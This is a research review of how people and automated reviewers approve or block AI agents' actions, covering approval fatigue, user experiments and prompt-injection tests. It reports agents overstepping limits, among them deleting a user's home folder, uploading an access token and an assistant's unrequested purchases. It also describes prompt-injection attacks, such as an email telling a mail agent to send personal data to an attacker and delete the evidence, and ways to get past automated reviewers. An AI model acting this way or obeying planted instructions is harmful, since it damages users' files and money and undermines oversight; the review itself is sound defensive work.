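Experienced users let Claude Code do more without asking. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes a study by Anthropic. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also found that experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. It notes that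 manual approval was the default, so some users may have been configuring the product to suit a preference they already had.

Experienced programmers may thus be supervising differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is a reasonable way to catch an agent that is slowly solving the wrong problem, but, as with Watch Mode, it offers much less protection against an injected action that takes only a second.

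### What programmers say about their approvals

Surveys can show whether people think they are reading the prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one description of how they handled requests:

| What respondents said | Share |
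|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| I mainly look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher, because people were describing their own behavior. In the interviews, some participants blamed the number of requests. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests", and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

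The respondents also said they varied their attention with the risk. 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they really do this, they could approve 97% of requests and still catch most of the dangerous ones. But the extra care would help less against a well-disguised injection. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

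Some limits were firmer, with 61.7% of respondents saying they would never let an agent have sensitive data and 58.9% saying the same of email or other personal information. Many consumer agents ask for that information during setup. A single careless approval can put much more at risk for someone who has connected an inbox than for a programmer who keeps the agent inside one project folder.

Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 developers about supervision more broadly. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Some wrote lists of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default controls. They talked most about checking the finished work, and one reported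 reading and approving every line.

Checking afterwards suits programming because version control saves earlier versions of the code, so people can reverse a bad change. The owner of the inbox could find the tax return in the sent folder afterwards, but couldn't get it back.

Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble than these developers. Consumers know less about what a command or tool can do, but they don't necessarily read requests less carefully. Akhawe and Felt found signs that technical skill can make people more willing to dismiss a warning. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux does nothing to prevent phishing. Chrome's malware warning showed the opposite pattern. Consumers may also get far fewer requests than programmers do. The Claude Code figures could therefore overstate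 consumers' fatigue and understate how often they misunderstand a request.

Companies that make agents now describe approval fatigue as a known problem. Anthropic says that frequent prompts lead people to "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Perplexity and Anthropic both called it a core vulnerability in their responses to NIST's request for information, and Microsoft argued in its response that people should be asked to review only actions with high impact or uncertain risk. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, reported that "permission fatigue" was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. These statements are in tension with terms that make users responsible for every action.

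### Reports of damaged and stolen files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software problems, and nearly all the agents were coding tools. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The researchers developed the categories by hand from 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed the results.

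Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review contributed to the failure in 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the agent asked for approval but told the user too little about what would happen. Six reports involved both. So in most of the 105 reports, there was no dialog for a tired user to misread. The researchers still attribute much of the automatic approval to fatigue, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. People may also leave careless clicks out of public reports, since they have little reason to admit them.

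One report shows how a permission can remain in force after the task it was granted for. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could clear up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also reproduce a prompt that OpenAI's Codex displayed after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense line of script, and one option was to approve the command and never be asked again about the program that edits files in place.

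These cases involve agent error, which was much more common in the collection than prompt injection:

| Cause attributed to the model (reports can have several) | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent did something that didn't match what the user intended | 130 |
| The agent didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| The agent followed planted instructions | 21 |

One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" also stands for that folder. Anthropic's internal incident log contains similar mistakes. Claude deleted shared copies of code in one case, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster in another, and tried to alter a live database in a third. Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager agent, not to an attacker.

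The ratio of 130 to 21 doesn't reliably show how often each happens. People notice when an agent wipes a folder, but they can miss the theft of a password because the original stays where it was. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user was aware of the harm, 8% of users never noticed it. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved the silent theft of passwords and keys. Some of the 21 injection reports may not describe actual losses, because the collection includes attacks that researchers only demonstrated.

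One agent destroyed irreplaceable documents in a user's iCloud storage, and another report describes the loss of personal data that had no backup. In 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the researchers knew whether recovery was possible, at least some of the loss was permanent. These reports show that agents can do lasting damage, but they can't establish how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people used the same agents without trouble.

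These records are also a poor source on consumer agents that work in online accounts. Zhong and colleagues looked only for misuse of files on the user's own computer, so their collection would leave out a fraudulent order placed through a shopping account or a tax return that an agent sent from someone's inbox.

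## What controlled experiments show about approving harmful actions

The refusal rates cited earlier, 13.6% and 59.6%, come from controlled experiments published in August 2026. One experiment interrupted paid testers with a dangerous command, and the other asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

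Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. With a sample this large, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap or how many testers got past 50 prompts. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to get that far, that would explain part of the decline. The early figure also fits poorly with Turan's simulated reviewer, which judged the first 25 requests perfectly, because these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much reason to be tired.

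Anthropic also ran its automated action review on the same commands. It reports the two totals and the two kinds of disagreement, from which the other numbers follow:

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated review would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the review alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the review caught but only 5% of those it missed. Six refusals are too few to estimate that second rate precisely, but the results give little reason to expect people to catch what an automated check misses.

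The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home, as seems to have happened in the laboratory studies of browser warnings. They also knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. That could have made them more alert, or made them hurry through the prompts to finish the coding, which they probably thought was the real test.

As with the approval rates, Anthropic had an interest in the result. It hasn't released the list of commands or reported how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much judgment went into the 13.6%, because a tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would do about as well.

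The experiment didn't involve prompt injection either, and the dangerous command didn't have to fit the task. A well-disguised injected action should be harder to spot than a command that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous, so in this respect 13.6% may be too high.

### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like the typical user of a consumer agent. After exclusions, the study had 113 participants, all US residents from the research platform UserTesting who didn't work in the software industry. They received $10 for a session that took about 11 minutes.

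All participants supervised the same scripted day. The assistant sorted an inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride, and 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass. The scenario included no attacker, so the overreach came from the assistant itself.

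Yan compared three ways of deciding what the assistant could do:

- **Approval of every action.** These 34 participants allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Model screening.** Before the study, a language model decided which actions could run without a question. It allowed eight and sent ten to the user. The 44 participants in this group all got the same ten.
- **Users' own rules.** These 35 participants began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

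| | Approval of every action | Model screening | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who reviewed every action clearly used some judgment, since they refused about 60% of the overreaching actions but only 5.9% of the necessary ones.

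The screening model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, so the 53.9% also consists entirely of refusals by people. It spared users eight questions about harmless actions, but they didn't refuse more of the overreach. Their refusal rate was slightly lower, though the difference could easily be chance. Eighteen requests were probably too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't contradict the argument that unnecessary questions wear people out. It does suggest that people will approve a good deal of overreach even when they get few questions.

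The answers depended heavily on the action. The table shows how often people approved each one when the assistant asked:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Model screening | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
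| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

### Why users' own rules blocked less

Of the 140 rules people set in advance, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Setting rules in advance should help because people can think calmly instead of deciding in the middle of a task, but an "ask" rule postpones the decision until then.

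The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered approval requests, of which participants approved 133 and refused 66. In total, 97 actions were blocked, and participants had explicitly approved about nine in ten of the 148 that went ahead.

People who set rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked to approve each action. Part of this gap is a selection effect. Someone with a "never" rule for private information gets no requests to read private messages, so the people who do get them are less cautious on average. But a gap remains when everyone is included. The assistant read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people who set rules (54%), including two whose "allow" rule let it do so without asking, and of 12 of the 34 who were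 asked about each action (35%).

Yan's data can't explain the rest. People who had set rules may have felt protected by them, or assumed that any request they received complied with the rules. Their earlier opinions didn't reliably stop them from approving overreach. Before the simulated day, participants had said what an assistant should do in eight example situations. Users with "ask" rules later received 56 requests for overreach that matched an example they had answered with "never", and they approved 24 of them.

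Stricter rules would have worked very well for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything necessary. But 23 of the 35 participants, who couldn't have known which actions were coming, chose "ask". In the other three categories, "never" would also have stopped six of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. The categories were too broad for someone who wanted to pay for a ride but not for insurance.

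Yan suggests narrower rules based on users' earlier answers. For example, after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person without asking, but keep asking about new recipients. Under such a rule, the agent in the inbox example would still need confirmation before sending the tax return to a stranger.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference. A company that judged its permission settings by asking users whether they felt in control would therefore have missed the weaker protection.

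### How far to trust Yan's figures

The most obvious weakness is the recruitment. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people and put them all in the group that set rules, to bring its size closer to the others, so 19 of that group's 35 members weren't randomly assigned. The extra recruits don't seem to have caused the result. In the original random sample, people with their own rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, compared with an adjusted difference of 20.1 points in the full sample. But the original sample had only 16 people with rules, and the 95% interval for its difference runs from about 10 to 40 points.

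The evidence is weaker for the comparison with model screening, where the adjusted difference of 14.5 points was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The 59.6% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Five of the eight example situations described an assistant doing something the user hadn't asked for, such as buying an optional pass or looking through private messages. These closely resembled six of the seven overreach actions, so participants had recently thought about nearly the same actions they were about to see. Nearly everybody approved the seventh, the call to the airport, perhaps because the examples hadn't prepared them for it or because the call sounds helpful and costs nothing.

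The call also shows that approving overreach isn't always an error. Nobody had told the assistant to phone the airport, but many travelers would be glad it did. Yan's percentages measure how often people kept the assistant to its assigned task, not how often they prevented harm. No real money or data was at risk, and the whole day took only a few minutes.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

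Neither experiment involved an outsider trying to influence the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer by studying dark patterns, which are website designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. The researchers counted letting a recording play as approval and skipping the task as disagreement. This resembles Watch Mode more than a confirmation, because the agent carries on unless the user steps in.

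People overseeing Operator avoided more of the traps than people working alone. They did better on ten of the 16 designs, equally well on four and worse on two. (The paper's text gives this as an improvement in 14 of 16, which is correct only if the ties count.) They avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. On a site that misled visitors into thinking they had to register, 25% of those overseeing Operator avoided the trap, compared with 40% of those working alone.

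Much of the improvement may have come from Operator. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With people overseeing it, the average avoidance rate was 98% on those 11 designs but only 54% on the five where it had needed an answer:

| Design on which Operator had stopped to ask | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
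|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people, so the individual rows are imprecise. Still, the supervisors did worst on the sites where the agent had most needed their help.

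Participants often succeeded without recognizing the trick. Many stopped the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Anthropic advises Cowork users to do much the same, and this is some evidence that the advice works when the odd behavior is visible and users have time to react. These participants could pause the recording and had nothing else to do.

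Watching also narrowed participants' attention. They said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Some looked only at the product or browser tab that Operator had chosen. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why it made its choices, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product. A user who doesn't know why the agent acted may similarly assume an innocent reason for an injected action.

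### Checking work that looks finished

People usually spend a few seconds on a confirmation. In two other experiments, participants had several minutes to look for ordinary mistakes, so the results suggest how much extra time and effort might help.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

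In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the compulsory checks, so laziness doesn't explain many of these failures. The difficulty was knowing what to look for. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they saw the evidence without realizing what it meant.

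Seeing failures helped participants fix hidden defects, though perhaps only briefly. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, consumers could be more likely to miss a suspicious request, because their agents may complete hundreds of harmless actions between one such request and the next.

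*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether a better display would help. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Microsoft's web agent Magentic-UI.

In the first study, people used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

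The second study tested three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

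In the third study, the researchers combined the most promising features in a new interface. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with it and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The paper's figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgments came from them no longer rejecting good answers. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old interface.

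The researchers wrote the new interface's annotations by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. A confirmation that repeats a misled agent's description has the same flaw, and a clearer layout could make the false description more convincing.

### Ordinary users facing a prompt injection

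No published trial seems to have asked ordinary users to confirm an injected action while they used a consumer agent for a task of their own. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports an experiment that exposed people to agents under attack, but measured whether they noticed anything wrong.

The 303 participants came from the research platform Prolific. They were well educated, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, so they weren't typical consumers. Each completed three of nine tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. In the task most like the inbox example, a hostile email contained instructions for a mail agent to collect personal details from other messages, send them to the attacker, and delete both the request and the reply. Other agents read instructions planted in a job applicant's résumé or on a web page.

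The participants didn't know that the study was about security. After the tasks, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", and counted "unsure" as well as "yes". The answers depended on the warning they had seen:

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| One general disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

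Even fewer understood what had happened. With only the disclaimer, 2.7% could correctly describe the attack.

For the mail agent, the share of participants who noticed something rose from 9.3% with the disclaimer to 15% with the interrupting alert. For a web search agent, the alert raised the share from 9.8% to 50%. Li and colleagues think an alert helps mainly when users can easily check what it is about. Participants could look at the search results again, but checking whether an email was genuine took more work.

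There are two reasons to be cautious about these percentages. First, the paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, one with about 100 people for each warning and the other with 183, 60 and 60. If the second set is right, the mail agent's 15% represents about three people out of 20. Second, some of the attacks were almost impossible to notice from the agent's output. For example, an AI travel agent added $10 to a rival company's fare, which would look like an ordinary price to anyone who didn't check it elsewhere.

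More importantly, the experiment doesn't show how many people would have refused to send the reply, because the mail agent sent it without asking and participants only had to acknowledge the alert. A person who didn't notice the theft might still have refused a dialog that said "Send your personal details to this address?"

Hossain and colleagues measured refusals, but their volunteers acted as reviewers and had no task of their own to finish. Researchers could combine the two approaches fairly easily, because Li and colleagues have released their test platform, which already includes a working email program and the hostile message. They could add a confirmation before the reply goes out and compare responses to it with responses to confirmations for ordinary mistakes. This would measure how often people refuse a harmful action while trying to finish their own task.

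### Why 13.6% and 59.6% differ

The experiments measured different failures, and only one of them consisted mainly of attacks through content that the agent read:

| Experiment | What was wrong | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, disclaimer only | Prompt injections and similar attacks | Prolific users, many of them technical | 8.6% noticed something |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | Paid testers in a coding study | 13.6% refused |
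| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in code | People who knew some Python | 39% fixed |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Harmful requests | Unpaid volunteers | 45% refused |
| Tang and colleagues, the five hardest designs | Manipulative websites | Adults from social media and word of mouth | 54% avoided |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Wrong answers | Technology company employees | 54% recognized |
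| Yan, approval of every action | Overreach | People outside the software industry | 59.6% refused |

Fatigue accounts for perhaps three or four points of the 46-point gap between Anthropic's result and Yan's, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

A more likely explanation is what people thought their task was. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, like someone supervising a new employee. Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and the prompts interrupted it. The two lowest results in the table come from people who were trying to get something else done, while the others mostly come from people whose main task was to judge or check an agent's work. Seven experiments with so many other differences can't prove that this is the cause. But most people use an agent to get an errand done, so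 they are probably more like the people who were trying to get something else done.

The wording probably mattered too. Yan described every action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", whereas a shell command can be hard to interpret even when read carefully. The frequency of harmful actions may also have mattered. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

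Neither stakes nor expertise explains the gap in any simple way. Nobody in either experiment could lose anything real, and Anthropic's commands would have done far more damage than a $12 insurance policy. Anthropic's testers presumably also knew more about software than Yan's participants, who refused far more often. Other studies have found mixed results on expertise. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. Li and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction: under the disclaimer, 6.8% of technical experts noticed something wrong, compared with 9.6% of other users.

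Yan's experiment has participants and wording better suited to studying a consumer agent, while Anthropic's is more realistic in how rare harmful actions are and how distracted participants are. Averaging the two rates wouldn't give a sensible estimate for injected actions, because refusals also depend on the proposed action, which the attacker chooses. Among the 34 participants in Yan's experiment who were asked to approve every action, the refusal rate ranged from 12% for the call to the airport to 79% for the public post. That range is wider than the gap between the two experiments.

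## What happens when automated checks replace the user's approval

Because users refuse so few harmful actions, companies have begun to replace some requests for approval with *automated action review*, in which a model or classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions. During 2026, Anthropic turned it from an experimental option for programmers into the default in several products, including some for people with no technical training.

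### The new default

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the company's version of automated review as a research preview. At the time, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments because the check might still allow some risky actions. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. It is now the default on every plan for people who start Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

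Anthropic's browser extension now uses the same mechanism to approve actions it classifies as safe, though users can switch this off, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April, but didn't make it the default. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) notes that in May Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless someone changed the setting, and Michael and Roesner found the same in their tests. Hall, an editor at 9to5Mac, reports that OpenAI at one point withheld automatic approval from its most powerful GPT-5.6 model as a precaution. ChatGPT still relies on app permissions and confirmations. Google's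 coding tool Antigravity has a "Turbo mode" that approves actions automatically, which *Options, Not Clicks* connects with a 2025 report of an agent deleting a user's entire D: drive.

### What the reviewer checks

Anthropic's documentation describes the order in which Claude Code settles an action:

1. If the action matches a rule the user has set, that rule usually decides it. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows anything run with Python.
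2. Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the folder where it is working, with a few exceptions.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, a second model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

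The reviewer reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or Claude's explanations. In the inbox example, it would see a request for a summary and then an attempt to email a file to an unfamiliar address. It could notice the mismatch, and the stranger's message can't mislead it directly because it never reads that message. A separate filter scans incoming content and warns Claude about text that looks like an attack.

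Suppose the user tells the agent to "send the receipts to my accountant" and the agent finds an address in the inbox. The automated reviewer can't determine whether that address came from the accountant's email or from an attacker's.

Codex, by contrast, runs most actions inside a sandbox without review, and its reviewer judges only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer does see the results of relevant tool calls. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

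Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how automated review reduces interruptions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, it would have interrupted users 720 times.

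The reviewer does not decide on every action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires Claude to always ask before entering potentially sensitive information into a website, and forbids it to make purchases or permanently delete messages in any mode. The guide also prohibits "completing instructions from emails or web content". This is close to a ban on obeying prompt injections, but it presumably works only when Claude recognizes them.

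### How often attacks still succeed

The figures that companies cite come from four quite different tests:

| Test | Who ran it | With automated review | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections against coding agents with browser tools | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5: 0 of 720 attempts each; GPT-5.6 Sol: 5.83% | The Claude models: 0.09% on average; GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.03% |
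| Prompt injections against Claude in Chrome | Anthropic | Opus 5 and Sonnet 5: 0%; Fable 5: 0.3% | Opus 5: 3.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections against three GPT-5.6 models | OpenAI | Not reported | 2.94% to 3.77% |
| Serious harm the user hadn't asked for, in flagged Claude Code sessions | Anthropic | 2.4% of sessions | 6.3% of sessions, with manual approval |

Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. The zero success rates for the Claude models mainly reflect the models' own resistance, since almost no attacks succeeded with the review switched off either. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even when all 720 attempts against a model fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%, and ten repeats of one scenario are weaker evidence than ten different scenarios.

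The Codex result is more informative about automated review because there were more attacks for the reviewer to catch. Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison between companies is less reliable. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and it gave both agents its own browser tools, so the test left out the protections built into each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

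In the Chrome test, Anthropic used attacks from professional red-teamers (people hired to break a system) and counted only those that reached the model. It checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were of low severity. The same model can get very different results depending on who designs the attacks. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 on Anthropic's earlier test, even without the extra safeguards, so the company retired that test. On the harder test, 3.8% succeeded. A company with better red-teamers may therefore report a higher attack success rate for an equally safe product.

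OpenAI's figures measure the models in its own test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that these figures don't give the probability of a breach in real use. The highest figure, 3.77%, is for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra gives 0.21%, so the GPT-5.6 results understate how well newer models resist attacks.

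The last row measures how often flagged sessions involved serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, not how often attacks succeeded. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm. Users chose between manual approval and auto mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work and their caution. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode's percentage would also be lower without the mode being any safer.

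In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal passwords or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the other categories, such as deleting or tampering with data, were included, though Trębacz and colleagues judged many of the additional attacks it missed too minor to block. Red-teamers also found ways to mislead Auto-review, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a guarantee.

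### One attempt and many

A success rate of 0.3% sounds negligible, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same chance and succeeded or failed independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − 0.997^200 ≈ 0.45

or about 45%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A rate of 0.3% could mean that every attack works three times in a thousand, or that one attack in 333 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who sends the same useless message 200 times gets nowhere, while one who has found the right message needs to send it only once.

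A malicious message that reaches a million agents, with a 0.3% chance of success against each, will succeed about 3,000 times on average, whether or not the agents fail independently. Correlation changes how much the results vary around that average. If all the agents shared one weakness, the attack would usually fail everywhere and occasionally succeed against everyone. This is more of a concern with automated review than with human approval, because millions of users may depend on one reviewer that makes the same mistake each time.

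### What gets past the reviewer

The results of all these attack tests depend on both how often planted text misleads the agent and how often the reviewer then catches the resulting action. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, separated the two by testing what a reviewer would allow if the agent had already proposed the attacker's action. Their tasks involved banking, travel, workplace chat and office software, which are closer to a consumer agent's work than programming is.

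In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect a different payment to them. Both actions use the same banking tool, so the automated reviewer has to judge the details. Across all the tasks, Claude Code's auto mode allowed everything the attacker needed in 74 of 581 attacks, or about 13%. A crude rule that allowed any use of the tools each task required would have let through 99 of 609, or 16%.

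The setup was artificial because the researchers wrote each action into the agent's system prompt to make the agent propose it, and they showed the reviewer no earlier steps. Auto mode was also built for programming, not for tasks like paying rent. But its 13% miss rate here is close to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, so both results suggest that roughly one in eight or nine harmful proposals gets through.

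Even with such a reviewer, the attack success rate can be very low. If 3.8% of attacks mislead the model and the reviewer misses 13% of those, about 0.5% succeed (0.038 × 0.13). This rough estimate assumes that the attacks that mislead the model are no harder than others for the reviewer to catch. An attacker who makes the harmful action look like part of the job is more likely to get past both the model and the reviewer.

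Reviewers, like users, can misjudge a command whose text doesn't reveal what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a command that tidies up a software project. A separate file specifies what the command deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one folder and source code in another. They tested six existing systems, including auto mode, on tasks with harm hidden in this way, and harm occurred in 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks.

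Their own system ran each command in a sealed environment first, showed the reviewer what had changed, and undid the change if the reviewer objected. It reduced the rate to 7.8% and blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. The method suits files better than email because nobody can undo a sent message, so the sealed environment has to block outgoing connections and report the attempt instead.

### Other ways to ask the user less

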